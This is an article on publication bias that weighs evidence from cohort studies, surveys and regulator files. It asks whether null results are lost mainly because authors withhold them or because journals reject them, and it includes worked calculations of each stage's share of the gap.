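# Whether publication bias comes from reviewers and editors or from authors' self-selection

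## The stages at which a null result can be lost

Publication bias occurs when a study's result affects whether it is published. In medicine, psychology, economics and other fields, studies that find a clear effect are published more often than studies that find none, so anyone who relies on the journals gets too favourable a picture of the treatments, policies and theories under test. It is less clear who does the selecting. Reviewers and editors may reject papers because they report null results, or authors may drop such papers before submitting them.

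Much of the evidence relies on statistical significance. Suppose researchers give a drug to one group of patients and a placebo to another, and the first group does better. Some difference would appear by chance even if the drug did nothing. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one the researchers saw if the drug had no effect (the "null hypothesis"). By convention, most fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A positive result is a significant one that supports the study's main hypothesis, though some medical studies count any significant difference as positive. A null result fails to support the hypothesis, usually because its p-value is too high.

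A null result does not prove that the effect is absent, since the study may have had too few participants to detect it. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. With 80% power, one study in five will miss the effect. An editor may therefore have a good reason to reject a small null study, which makes prejudice against null results harder to identify.

After finishing a study, researchers decide whether to write a paper and then whether to send it to a journal. An editor may reject the paper without review (a desk rejection) or send it to reviewers, other researchers in the field who recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. If the journal rejects the paper, the researchers can try another journal or put the paper away. Finished studies that are never published make up the "file drawer".

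### How the question arose

Complaints about unreported work are older than scientific journals. Dickersin (1990), in *The Existence of Publication Bias and Risk Factors for Its Occurrence*, quotes the chemist Robert Boyle, who complained in 1661 that men were suppressing good experiments because they felt obliged to write whole systems or nothing. Counting began much later. In 1959 Theodore Sterling reported that, in a year of articles from four psychology journals of the mid-1950s, 97% of those that used significance tests rejected the null hypothesis.

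Rosenthal (1979) named the problem of missing studies in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*. Rosenthal described an extreme case in which every effect that researchers test is actually zero, 5% of the tests come out significant by chance, journals publish those 5%, and the other 95% stay in file drawers at the lab. The article also gave a way to calculate how many unseen null results would overturn a conclusion. Papers that journals have rejected can end up in the drawer too, although the name suggests that their authors never submitted them.

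In 1995, Sterling and two colleagues returned to the subject with a sample from eleven major journals. Schimmack (2016), in *Reported Success Rates, Actual Success Rates, and Publication Bias In Psychology*, reports their finding that 93% to 98% of studies in the four psychology journals rejected the null hypothesis in 1986–87, compared with 95% to 99% three decades earlier. Medical journals were more willing to publish nonsignificant results.

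There are two ways to explain such figures. Either psychologists almost always test true hypotheses with powerful studies, or null results go missing. Sterling and colleagues compared the two with a simple formula:

share of significant results = (share of hypotheses that are false × 0.05) + (share that are true × average power)

The share of significant results is highest when every hypothesis is true, and it then equals the average power. A 95% success rate would therefore require at least 95% power, which the three found contrary to common experience. Even at a generous 80% power, a fifth of all studies should come out null, so at least 15 of the 95 percentage points need another explanation. Schimmack puts the real success rate in psychology laboratories lower still, somewhere between 30% and 60%, partly because a large project that repeated published psychology experiments got significant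 results only about 35% of the time. Both of Schimmack's methods start from published studies, so the rate for all studies may be even lower.

None of this showed who was responsible for the bias. A survey by Dickersin and others gave reason to doubt that it starts with editors, which Dickersin later noted medical writers had tended to assume. They asked researchers who had published clinical trials about their unpublished ones. The new treatment came out ahead in 55% of the published trials but only 14% of the completed unpublished ones. Trials went unpublished mainly because the investigators had never written them up.

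### Whose behaviour the term covers

Dickersin's definition of publication bias, which many later authors have adopted, covers investigators who submit work according to the direction or strength of their findings, and reviewers and editors who accept it on the same basis. *Finding the Missing Science* (Cooper, DeNeve and Charlton, 1997) contrasts a 1990 definition that covers only the acceptance or rejection of submitted manuscripts with a 1994 definition that covers any decision to publish that the results influence. *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) uses "publication bias" only for what reviewers and editors do, and "p-hacking" for what authors do.

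Under the narrow usage, each party's selection has its own label, so authors by definition cause no publication bias, however many null results they withhold. Under the broad usage, either party could cause it, so the two sources need separate names. Author selection means authors' choices, after seeing the results, about what to write up, submit or include in a paper. Editorial selection means decisions by reviewers and editors that depend on a paper's result.

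P-hacking usually means trying different analyses or samples until something becomes significant. Uri Simonsohn, writing on the methodology blog Data Colada in 2016, distinguished it from the file drawer, in which researchers leave out whole studies with p-values above 0.05. When researchers p-hack, they leave out analyses with such p-values from a study that they do report. A count of missing studies will not detect these lost null results, because the study still reaches the journal and looks like a positive one.

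### Three chances, multiplied

Write r for the result of a study's main test. For the study to reach print, its authors must write it up, they must submit it, and a journal must accept it. The chance of all three is a product:

P(published | r) = P(written up | r) × P(submitted | written up, r) × P(accepted | submitted, r)

The vertical bar means "given", so each chance applies only to the studies that passed the previous step. Since authors can try several journals, the third factor is the chance that some journal eventually accepts the paper, which depends only partly on the acceptance rate at any one journal.

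Now divide the chance for a positive study by the chance for a null one. The result is again a product, of three ratios, one for each stage. Logarithms turn products into sums:

log(total ratio) = log(write-up ratio) + log(submission ratio) + log(acceptance ratio)

Each stage's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the sum of the logarithms for all stages. If both kinds of study are equally likely to pass a stage, its ratio is 1, so its logarithm and share are both 0. If null results are more likely to pass, the stage's share is negative.

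Take an invented field in which researchers finish 1,000 positive and 1,000 null studies.

| Stage | Positive studies | Null studies | Ratio of chances | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written up | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 4 | 50% |
| Submitted | 640 of 800 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 2 | 25% |
| Accepted | 320 of 640 (50%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 2 | 25% |
| Whole path | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 16 | 100% |

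A positive study is 16 times as likely to reach print. Authors account for three quarters of the gap and journals for one quarter.

Simply counting lost null studies would put the journals' part much lower, since journals reject only 60 of the 980, or 6%. But journals see only the 80 null papers that authors send them, and among those they add as much bias, proportionally, as authors do at the submission stage. The count also ignores the positive studies that are lost. If authors left half of all their studies unwritten whatever the result, many studies would go unpublished, but the write-up stage would add nothing to the bias. So the finding that most unpublished studies were never submitted, which is common in medicine, does not by itself show that authors cause most of the bias. Showing that requires comparing the rates at which positive and null studies are lost.

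The shares show the stage at which null results are lost, but not who is responsible. If an author shelves a null result because they expect editors to reject it, the loss adds to the submission ratio, even though the author was responding to the journals' preferences, real or imagined.

### Two surveys of psychologists

Hubbard and Armstrong (1992), in *Are Null Results Becoming an Endangered Species in Marketing?*, report figures that correspond almost directly to these stages, from Coursol and Wagner's 1986 survey of counselling psychologists. The 609 respondents had submitted 82% of their studies with positive outcomes and 43% of those with neutral or negative outcomes. Journals accepted 80% of the 106 submitted papers with significant results and 50% of the 28 with null results.

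If write-up and submission are treated as one step, positive studies were about 1.9 times as likely as null studies to complete it, and 1.6 times as likely to be accepted once submitted. Together, these ratios make a positive study about three times as likely to be published. On a log scale, authors account for roughly 58% of that gap and journals for 42%. This fairly even split is based on the respondents' own accounts and on only 28 null papers. If journals had accepted 18 of those papers instead of 14, their share would have dropped to about a quarter.

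Cooper and colleagues found a much larger imbalance by starting from a list of studies made before there were any results. They asked 33 researchers what had happened to 159 studies that a psychology department's ethics committee had approved between 1986 and 1988. Of these, 117 reached a significance test. The researchers submitted 53 of the 72 studies with significant results for publication (74%), and two of the 45 without (4%). The submission rate was about 17 times higher for significant results, before any editor had seen the papers. With only two null papers submitted, there are too few to calculate a useful acceptance rate for comparison.

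When Cooper and colleagues asked researchers why studies had gone unpublished, the researchers cited lack of interest, or never having aimed to publish, more often than nonsignificant results. Some of the studies were class projects, which might explain part of the gap but can hardly explain a ratio of 17. Researchers may also have lost interest because their results were null. Null results may lie behind some of the methodological explanations too, since all eight researchers who blamed a design flaw for the lack of a written summary also gave another reason, such as dull or nonsignificant results.

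### Why published papers cannot identify the stage

A reader of the journals in the invented field sees 340 papers, 94% of them positive. In a second invented field, authors ignore their results when deciding what to write up and submit. They write up 80% of their studies of either kind and submit 80% of those, so journals receive 640 positive and 640 null papers. The journals accept half of the positive papers and about 3% of the null ones, and so they also publish 320 positive papers and 20 null ones. No analysis of those 340 results could tell the two fields apart, because the number of published papers of each kind reflects only the product of the write-up, submission and acceptance rates.

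P-hacking makes it harder to tell whether the bias comes from authors or journals. Researchers often plot the test statistics in published papers and find suspiciously many just past the threshold for significance. Brodeur and colleagues point out that honest authors may have submitted a smooth spread of results, from which journals picked the significant ones. But authors may equally have p-hacked so heavily that the submissions were more distorted than the published papers, and peer review reduced the distortion.

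Trends over time have the same problem. Hubbard and Armstrong found that null results in three marketing journals fell from 11.4% of papers with significance tests in 1974–79 to 5.7% in the 1980s, but they could not be sure that publication bias was the reason. Competition for space might have grown, researchers might have learned to design studies that avoid null results, or they might have become less willing to submit null results.

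*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) uses replication projects and collections of studies on one topic to estimate how the probability of publication varies with a study's result. This makes it possible to correct published estimates, which is valuable whoever did the selecting. But the method estimates only the left-hand side of the equation above, leaving the three factors on the right unknown.

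Measuring the loss of null results at each stage requires counting studies before they are published. *Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts* (Song, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues, 2009) groups such counts by the stage at which they begin. An inception cohort is a group of studies that researchers identify before the results are known, for example at ethics approval, and follow to publication or abandonment. It captures the combined losses from all stages. A submission cohort follows manuscripts from their arrival at a journal to its decision, so it captures only the losses at that stage. In a few cases, such as a grant programme for survey experiments, researchers have observed each stage separately.

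Comparing cohorts takes care because medical researchers usually report odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Unlike ratios of probabilities, the odds ratios for each stage do not multiply to give the ratio for the whole path. In the table above, the odds ratios for the three stages are 16, 6 and 3. Their product is 288, but the odds ratio for the whole path is about 23.

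### Different remedies for authors and journals

Dickersin wanted investigators to report every study and editors to adopt formal policies of judging papers on quality. But she doubted that everyone would comply, and preferred a public register that listed all trials from their start. A register lets outsiders see which studies are missing, though it doesn't make anyone write them up. Dickersin and Chalmers (2010), in *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research*, recount that little came of this until 2004, when New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for suppressing evidence of possible harm from an antidepressant. Leading medical journals then announced that they would consider only trials registered before enrolling patients. Economists and psychologists have tried similar measures against p-hacking, chiefly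 public plans that fix the analysis in advance.

Other remedies change how journals select studies. Editors can tell reviewers to disregard significance, or they can accept a study based on its design before the results exist. Some journals have set aside space for null results, as the *Journal of the American Medical Association* did about once a month from 1962 to 1968.

How much journals can reduce publication bias depends on the stage at which null results are lost. Suppose that editors in both invented fields began to accept null papers as readily as positive ones. In the second field, where authors submit everything alike, the number of published null studies would rise from 20 to 320. In the first, it would rise only from 20 to 40, because authors never submitted the other null papers. The increase there would be larger if authors who had held back for fear of rejection learned of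 the change and started to submit.

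## Medical studies followed from ethics approval to publication

Before researchers at a hospital or university can run a study on people, an ethics committee has to approve the plan. The committee's files therefore list studies before anyone knows their results, including studies that nobody will ever write up. To build an inception cohort from these files, a research team takes every study the committee approved over some period, waits several years, and then contacts the investigators. The team asks whether they started and finished the study, what the main analysis showed, and whether a journal published it and, if not, why. It then compares the publication rates of positive and null studies.

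The files contain the plan of each study but not its outcome, so the team depends on the investigators for that information. Some of them will have moved away, forgotten the details or decided not to answer.

### Oxford, Baltimore and Sydney

Easterbrook and colleagues (1991), in *Publication bias in clinical research*, followed 487 projects that an Oxford ethics committee had approved between 1984 and 1987. By May 1990 the investigators had analysed 285 of them and published 52% of those. After adjustment for other features of the studies, the odds of publication were 2.32 times as high for statistically significant results as for results that showed no difference between the groups (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 4.28). Significant results also tended to appear in more frequently cited journals, an advantage that a count of published and unpublished studies does not capture.

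*Factors influencing publication of research results* (Dickersin, Min and Meinert, 1992) followed an older and larger cohort of 737 studies that two review boards at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore had approved in or before 1980. Of the studies with a finished analysis, 81% of those from the medical school and hospital had been published, compared with 66% of those from the school of public health. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.54 (1.63 to 3.94), close to the Oxford figure.

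In *Publication bias*, Stern and Simes (1997) identified 748 studies that a Sydney hospital's ethics committee had approved between 1979 and 1988. Investigators returned questionnaires on 520 of them, and 218 had results from a significance test. Journals had published or accepted 99 of the 146 studies with significant results (68%) and 23 of the 52 with null results (44%). The odds ratio was 2.66, but studies with significant results were only about one and a half times as likely to be published as those with null results.

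Null studies also took longer to publish. The median time from ethics approval to publication was 4.8 years for significant results and 8.0 years for null ones, and after five years an estimated 52% of significant studies were in print, compared with 27% of null ones. Someone who reviews the evidence on a new treatment will therefore tend to see the favourable studies first, even if the others appear eventually. Stern and Simes probably also counted some null studies as unpublished that came out later, because they sent out their questionnaire in 1992, less than five years after the committee approved the latest studies.

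The overall size of the bias was similar in the three cohorts, but they differed in where it was worst. In Oxford, Easterbrook and colleagues found it in observational and laboratory studies (odds ratio 3.79) but saw no sign of it in randomised trials (0.84, with an interval from 0.34 to 2.09). In Sydney it was stronger among clinical trials than among all the studies with significance tests. *Publication bias: the problem that won't go away* (Dickersin and Min, 1993) pooled four follow-up investigations and found an odds ratio of 8.72 for 200 randomised trials, with an interval from 1.91 to almost 40. A later review of five cohorts, *Publication bias in clinical trials due to statistical significance*, found an odds ratio of 3.90 for trials. At that ratio, if journals publish 41% of negative trials, they publish 73% of positive ones. The 41% is the median of the five cohorts, which ranged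 from 11% to 85%.

### Submission and acceptance in Sydney

Stern and Simes also counted submissions, so their data can separate authors' decisions to submit from journals' decisions to publish. Investigators had submitted 114 of the 146 significant studies (78%) and 28 of the 52 null ones (54%). Of those submitted, 87% of the significant studies and 82% of the null ones had been published or were in press.

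Studies with significant results were 1.45 times as likely to be submitted as null studies and, once submitted, 1.06 times as likely to be accepted. On the log scale from the previous section, authors account for about 87% of the gap and journals for 13%. The journals' share depends on only 28 null papers, five of which had not been accepted when the investigators answered. Three more rejections would have raised that share to about a third, and two more acceptances would have put null papers slightly ahead of significant ones. The data clearly show a gap at submission, but the gap at acceptance could be anywhere from zero to moderate.

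Some null results were lost even earlier. Investigators in Sydney abandoned 70 studies after starting them. They stopped six of these, all clinical trials, because the early results were negative. Stopping such a trial may be right for the patients, but it leaves no finished analysis to write up.

At any given time, unpublished studies with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 were being published at about 0.4 times the rate of unpublished studies with clearly null results, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance. Stern and Simes suggested that inconclusive results may discourage researchers, or editors, even more than negative ones.

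### What investigators said about unpublished studies

The claim that authors cause most publication bias in medicine owes much to a finding from Baltimore. Investigators there reported that journals had rejected only six of the 124 analysed studies that remained unpublished. Dickersin, Min and Meinert concluded that, contrary to popular opinion, the bias originates mainly with investigators.

Investigators reported that journals had rejected only six of the 124 unpublished studies. This count cannot by itself show how much of the bias came from authors and how much from journals, but it limits how much journals can have contributed. The publication rates at the two schools imply that at least 240 other studies were published. Suppose that all six rejected papers reported null results. If investigators had submitted 60 null papers, journals would still have published 90% of them; if they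 had submitted only 30, journals would have published 80%. Journals could have rejected a large share of null papers only if investigators submitted very few, which would mean that authors had already withheld most of them. This argument assumes that investigators reported rejections accurately. Some who cited a lack of time may have run out of time after one or two rejections.

Dickersin and Min went further in their pooled analysis and attributed every failure to publish to the investigators. This is hard to reconcile with the six rejections in Baltimore, and later surveys do not support it either. *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?* (Song, Loke and Hooper, 2014) covers 54 surveys of investigators with unpublished work. In the 30 surveys that allowed the calculation, the share of unpublished studies that investigators had never submitted to a journal ranged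 from 55% to 100%, with a median of 85%. The reasons varied widely between surveys.

| Reason for not publishing | Median share of unpublished studies | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time or low priority | 33% | 11–60% |
| Study incomplete or ongoing | 15% | 3–56% |
| Study not meant for publication | 14% | 3–38% |
| Results unimportant or negative | 12% | 1–34% |
| Fear of rejection | 12% | 6–26% |
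| Poor quality or design | 11% | 2–32% |
| Problems with authors or co-authors | 10% | 4–23% |
| Problems with a sponsor or funder | 9% | 5–24% |
| Rejection by a journal | 6% | 2–27% |

Half of the surveys covered people who had presented a study at a conference and never published it in full. Only seven drew their unpublished studies from cohorts of research protocols. A separate review of conference presenters, *Authors report lack of time as main reason for unpublished research*, also found that lack of time was the most common reason, at about 30%.

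Researchers most often said they had not published a study because they lacked time. Lack of time produces bias only if researchers spend the time they have on their positive results. Song, Loke and Hooper thought it logical that they would, because positive results have a better chance of getting into a prestigious journal. A survey cannot detect this if it records "no time" for both positive and negative studies without comparing the two.

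### Psychologists' studies compared

Cooper and colleagues used the same method as the medical cohorts to study one psychology department, and found a far wider gap at submission. Class projects probably explain less of that gap than it might seem, because many of them dropped out before the comparison. Investigators never analysed the data from 30 completed studies, 27 of which were undergraduate class projects.

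Investigators wrote up most of the studies they analysed (105 of 121) in some form, but prepared only 55 as an article or book chapter. Their reasons for not doing so with the other 50 were that publication had not been an aim (48%), that there were no significant results (22%) and that the results were not interesting (20%). They could give more than one reason. They submitted all 55 of the articles and chapters. Of these, 41 had been published, five were still in progress, and the investigators had withdrawn nine, six of them after a rejection.

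By contrast, Coursol and Wagner's 1986 survey of counselling psychologists, which Hubbard and Armstrong summarise, found a substantial gap at acceptance as well as submission.

| Study | Submitted, positive v null | Accepted once submitted, positive v null | Authors' share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern and Simes (medicine) | 78% v 54% | 87% v 82% | about 87% |
| Coursol and Wagner (psychology) | 82% v 43% | 80% v 50% | about 58% |
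| Cooper and colleagues (psychology) | 74% v 4% | too few null papers | unknown |

The Sydney cohort and Coursol and Wagner's survey each include 28 submitted null papers. Journals accepted 23 of the Sydney papers but only 14 of those in the survey, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce. Psychology journals may have been harsher on null results, which would fit the lower share they publish. A null result in medicine can also have an obvious use, since it may lead doctors to stop giving a treatment. But Coursol and Wagner also used a different method. They asked psychologists about their own past work rather than starting from an ethics committee's list, and researchers may remember a rejected null paper better than one they never submitted.

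Hubbard and Armstrong cite another survey that found a gap at the journal stage. Members of a society for research on the menstrual cycle reported publishing 73% of their papers with significant results and 54% of those with null results. The Sydney finding of near-equal acceptance therefore cannot be generalized to every field. Still, all three studies in the table show a clear gap at submission, and this gap is larger than the one at the journal stage wherever both stages can be compared.

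### How far to trust the investigators' answers

Investigators were reporting on their own conduct. Cooper and colleagues warned that people explain their failures in flattering ways, and a researcher may prefer to blame a heavy workload than to admit withholding an unwelcome result. But a researcher who wants to look good also has reason to blame the editors, and few did. The low number of reported rejections is therefore more believable than the stated motives.

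A more serious difficulty is that authors may hold back null studies because they expect journals to reject them. Stern and Simes could not rule out that investigators had learned to do this from earlier rejections. In the surveys that Song, Loke and Hooper collected, fear of rejection was twice as common a reason for not publishing as rejection itself, although only nine surveys reported it. No study had established why those authors expected rejection. They had some reason to, since only 12% of high-quality medical journals explicitly invited sound research regardless of its results. Hubbard and Armstrong mention a survey in which 61% of authors in education and psychology believed that journals would publish only significant findings.

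Authors who gave "not interesting" as their reason for not publishing may also have expected rejection, because editors care about interest too. For a 2007 study by Dickersin, Ssemanda and colleagues, *What do the JAMA editors say when they discuss manuscripts*, editors of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* wrote down their reasons for and against taking papers further. Of 603 written reasons, 42 concerned whether the topic or results were interesting, and only 12 concerned whether the results were positive or negative. An author who shelves a null study as dull may be making the same judgement an editor would have made, without thinking of it as fear of rejection.

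Cooper and colleagues found that researchers had offered half of their significant results for presentation at a professional meeting, but only three of the 45 nonsignificant ones. Meetings usually require less work than journals and reject fewer submissions. If researchers had believed in their null results and held them back only because of editors, they should have offered more of them to meetings. At best, this suggests that fear of journals is not the whole explanation, since researchers could also have expected an unenthusiastic audience.

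Null studies may also go unpublished because they are worse studies, for instance with samples that are too small. Dickersin, Min and Meinert found no link between sample size and publication, but Easterbrook and colleagues did. In Sydney, adjusting for funding and research design barely changed the gap in publication between significant and null studies, and among studies with at least 100 participants, significant ones were still published at twice the rate of null ones. Differences in size and design therefore explain little of the bias. These comparisons don't cover other faults, such as patients dropping out or a measurement failing, which investigators may notice only when a result disappoints them.

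The cohort studies rely on investigators to say what their main result was. Researchers who tried several outcomes and published the one with a positive result may sincerely report the study as positive. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, examined twenty cohort studies of randomised trials and found only two that followed trials from an approved protocol to the publication of individual outcomes.

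### Trials in the files of a drug regulator

A drug company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support its application. The protocol fixes the main outcome in advance, and the company later submits the results and raw data, so research on these trials doesn't have to rely on investigators' memories.

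Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the trials published in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment, and 11 were published as if they had been positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' average advantage over placebo looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

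The files contain no record of submissions, and Turner and colleagues said they could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit the 22 missing trials or journals had rejected them. In nine of the 11 recast trials, the article left out the nonsignificant result on the planned main outcome. In the other two, the article gave that result less prominence than a more favourable one. Reviewers might have encouraged some of these changes, but the people who held the data and wrote the articles had to make them.

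A positive trial was 2.5 times as likely as one of the other 36 to be published, and almost 12 times as likely to be published in a form that agreed with the FDA. On the log scale, the recasting of those 11 trials accounts for about 63% of the larger gap, and missing trials account for 37%. Researchers who checked only whether each trial in a cohort was published would have missed the recasting, which is the part of the bias most clearly due to authors and sponsors.

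Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), using 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were published accurately, six remained unpublished, and two appeared only in a pooled analysis that reported a positive result. They calculated that accurate reporting of negative trials had risen from 11% to 47%.

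Publication of negative trials varied by drug. All five negative trials of vortioxetine and levomilnacipran were published accurately, while none of the five negative trials of vilazodone were published. A company's policy on what to submit could easily have produced that split, but a general dislike of negative trials among editors is unlikely to have done so. Public registration may also have mattered. All eight negative trials with a registry number in the 2022 paper were published in some form, compared with one of the seven without. But five of those seven were the vilazodone trials, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the conduct of one drug's sponsors.

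## Trial reports followed from submission to a medical journal's decision

The regulator's files show which antidepressant trials were never published, but not whether anyone submitted them to a journal. Only the journals' own confidential records can show that. To build a submission cohort, researchers get access to these records and classify the main result of every manuscript of a given type submitted during a set period. They then compare the acceptance rates of positive and null papers.

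Any gap between those rates arises at the journal, but it need not come from a dislike of null results. The null papers might describe smaller or weaker studies, so researchers usually adjust for features such as sample size and design. They also have to classify each result as the authors reported it. The 11 recast antidepressant trials, for example, would have counted as positive in a submission cohort.

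### Controlled trials at JAMA

*Publication bias in editorial decision making* (Olson, Rennie and colleagues, 2002) followed 745 reports of controlled trials submitted to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* between February 1996 and August 1999. It counted a result as positive if the paper reported a significant difference on the trial's primary outcome. The journal published 78 of the 383 positive papers (20.4%), 51 of the 341 null ones (15.0%), and 4 of the 21 with unclear results.

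Positive papers were 1.36 times as likely to be published as null ones (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.88). If JAMA accepted 15% of null papers, that interval would put its acceptance rate for positive papers between 15%, the same as for null papers, and 28%. Adjusting for the trials' characteristics and quality lowered the estimate slightly, to an odds ratio of 1.30 (0.87 to 1.96). With the same 15% rate for null papers, JAMA would accept between 13% and 26% of comparable positive ones.

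Olson and colleagues correctly concluded that they had not found a statistically significant difference, but others have cited the study for stronger claims. Dickersin and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the JAMA study had found little or no bias against negative results, and other researchers have cited it as finding no difference. The study had limited statistical power, however. With about 360 papers in each group, it would miss a true difference between 15% and 20% more often than not. The true rates would have to be about 15% and 23% for it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

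The best estimate from JAMA, 1.36, is not small compared with other ratios in this field. In Stern and Simes's Sydney cohort, where authors seemed to account for nearly all of the bias, positive studies were 1.45 times as likely as null ones to be submitted.

### Drug trials at eight journals

The most even acceptance rates come from van Lent, Overbeke and Out (2014), in *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias*. They searched 15,972 research manuscripts submitted to the general medical journal *BMJ* and seven specialty journals between January 2010 and April 2012, and found 472 reports of randomised drug trials. They counted a significant difference as positive only if it favoured the drug under test, a narrower definition than the one used at JAMA. In trials designed to show that two treatments were equivalent, they counted equivalence as positive.

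They also recorded whether editors had rejected a paper at once or only after outside review.

| Outcome | Positive (287 papers) | Null (185 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection | 135 (47.0%) | 86 (46.5%) |
| Rejection after review | 91 (31.7%) | 61 (33.0%) |
| Published | 60 (20.9%) | 38 (20.5%) |

Authors withdrew one positive paper before any decision. Journals accepted 40% of the positive papers sent for review and 38% of the null ones. So the similar overall acceptance rates do not result from editors favoring one kind of result when screening submissions and reviewers then reversing that preference.

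After adjustment, the odds ratio for publication was 1.00, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.66, so positive and null papers had equal estimated odds. The interval is somewhat wider than the one for JAMA. If journals accept 20.5% of null papers, it is consistent with their accepting anywhere from 14% to 30% of positive ones. The study would probably have detected a very large preference, because it detected other differences. Journals published 31% of multicentre trials but only 11% of single-centre ones, and 28% of trials with more than 100 participants but 15% of smaller ones.

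Acceptance rates also varied by journal, and null papers had the higher rate at six of the eight. The *BMJ* published 18% of its null papers and 12% of its positive ones. The *Annals of the Rheumatic Diseases*, which accounted for a third of all acceptances, published 25 of 37 positive papers (68%) and eight of 19 null ones (42%). The other seven journals together published 14% of their positive papers and 18% of their null ones. The two kinds of paper tied overall because one journal accepted positive papers at a much higher rate and several accepted them at a slightly lower one. Chance could explain much of this variation, since most of the journals accepted fewer than ten papers of either kind, and van Lent and colleagues advised caution about the figures for single journals. Journals may not favour positive results on average, but a particular journal still might.

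### General and orthopaedic journals

Lee, Boyd and colleagues (2006), in *Predictors of publication*, expected to find that editors favoured significant results. They studied 1,107 manuscripts of many designs, submitted to the *BMJ*, the *Lancet* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2003 and early 2004. The journals accepted 68 (6%) and rejected 70% without review. Among papers with a statistical test, 87% of those submitted and 83% of those accepted had significant results. The adjusted odds ratio for acceptance, comparing significant with null results, was 0.83, slightly in favour of null papers, but its confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 1.96.

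That range is so wide because the percentages imply only seven accepted papers with null results. Lee and colleagues took their findings to suggest that publication bias does not arise at the editorial level. But their data are just as compatible with editors giving significant results nearly double the odds of acceptance. They had stronger evidence that editors rewarded sound methods. Each additional tenth of a point on a quality scale from 0 to 2 raised the odds of acceptance by 39%.

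Two cohorts come from the American edition of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*. In the first, published in 2007, Lynch and colleagues found no evidence that editors favoured positive results, although commercially funded studies did better than others, according to van Lent and colleagues. In the second, *Publication Bias in Orthopaedic Research* (2008), Okike, Kocher and colleagues analysed 855 manuscripts submitted between January 2004 and June 2005. Three reviewers graded the direction of each result without knowing the journal's decision. The journal had accepted 132 of 620 positive papers (21.3%) and 54 of the other 235 (23.0%). The only feature clearly linked to acceptance was the level of evidence, a grade for the strength of a study's design.

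The 156 manuscripts with the strongest designs fit this pattern less well. The journal accepted 37% of those with positive results, 36% of those with neutral results and 5% of those with negative results. The difference was significant (p = 0.02) but rests on very few papers, and neutral results, the more common kind of null result, did about as well as positive ones. Still, editors had the least justification for rejecting negative results in this subgroup, because the studies were the best designed.

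| Cohort | Manuscripts | Positive share of submissions | Accepted, positive v null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 745 | 51% | 20.4% v 15.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,107 | 87% of those with a test | about 5% v 7% |
| Okike and colleagues | 855 | 73% | 21.3% v 23.0% |
| van Lent and colleagues | 472 | 61% | 20.9% v 20.5% |

### Inception and submission cohorts compared

Song and colleagues pooled the cohorts of each kind that existed by 2009. Their submission cohorts were the two orthopaedic ones, the JAMA one and the one from the three general journals.

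| Follow-up begins | Cohorts pooled | Odds ratio for publication, positive v other results |
|---|---|---|
| Before results are known | 12 | 2.78 (2.10 to 3.69) |
| Submission to a drug regulator | 4 | 5.00 (2.01 to 12.45) |
| Presentation at a conference | 27 | 1.70 (1.44 to 2.02) |
| Submission to a journal | 4 | 1.06 (0.80 to 1.39) |

The interval for submission cohorts ends well below the start of the interval for inception cohorts, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. Song and colleagues concluded that the bias arises mainly before submission. This comparison is the best general evidence for that view, and is stronger than any single cohort's failure to find a significant gap.

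One weakness is that Song and colleagues had to accept a loose definition of "positive" to include all the cohorts, counting results described as important, striking or confirmatory. When they compared only statistically significant with nonsignificant results, four inception cohorts (2.40, from 1.18 to 4.88) and two submission cohorts (1.15, from 0.64 to 2.10) remained, and the two intervals overlap a great deal.

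Odds ratios also make the contrast look larger than it is. If 44% of null studies are eventually published, as in Sydney, an odds ratio of 2.78 means that 69% of positive studies are, which makes them 1.56 times as likely to be published. If a journal accepts 20% of null papers, the pooled estimate of 1.06 implies that it accepts 21% of positive ones, or 1.05 times the rate. The top of the interval implies 26%, or 1.29 times the rate. On the log scale used earlier, a ratio of 1.05 would be about a tenth of the total gap, and a ratio of 1.29 would be more than half of it. The central estimate supports the usual conclusion that authors do most of the selecting, but the interval doesn't rule out a substantial role for journals, at least if the preference at one journal carries through to whether a paper is ever published.

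### After the first rejection

A journal's preference for positive papers often won't carry through to publication overall, because authors can submit elsewhere. If every journal had JAMA's acceptance rates and authors kept submitting, positive papers would be 1.36 times as likely as null ones to be accepted at the first attempt, but only 1.22 times as likely to be accepted within five attempts and 1.12 times within ten. But if authors give up sooner on null papers, a small preference at each journal could lead to a larger gap in publication, and a study that follows papers only to one journal's decision would miss it.

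Since 2009 GlaxoSmithKline, which New York's attorney general had sued five years earlier, has required its staff to submit nearly all human studies of its drugs to a journal within 18 months. Evoniuk, Mansi and colleagues, who worked for the company, traced 1,064 of these studies in *Impact of study outcome on submission and acceptance metrics* (2017). Staff had submitted 92% of the 155 studies with results unfavourable to the drug and 79% of the 321 with favourable ones. Most of the favourable studies they did not submit compared different formulations of the same medicine.

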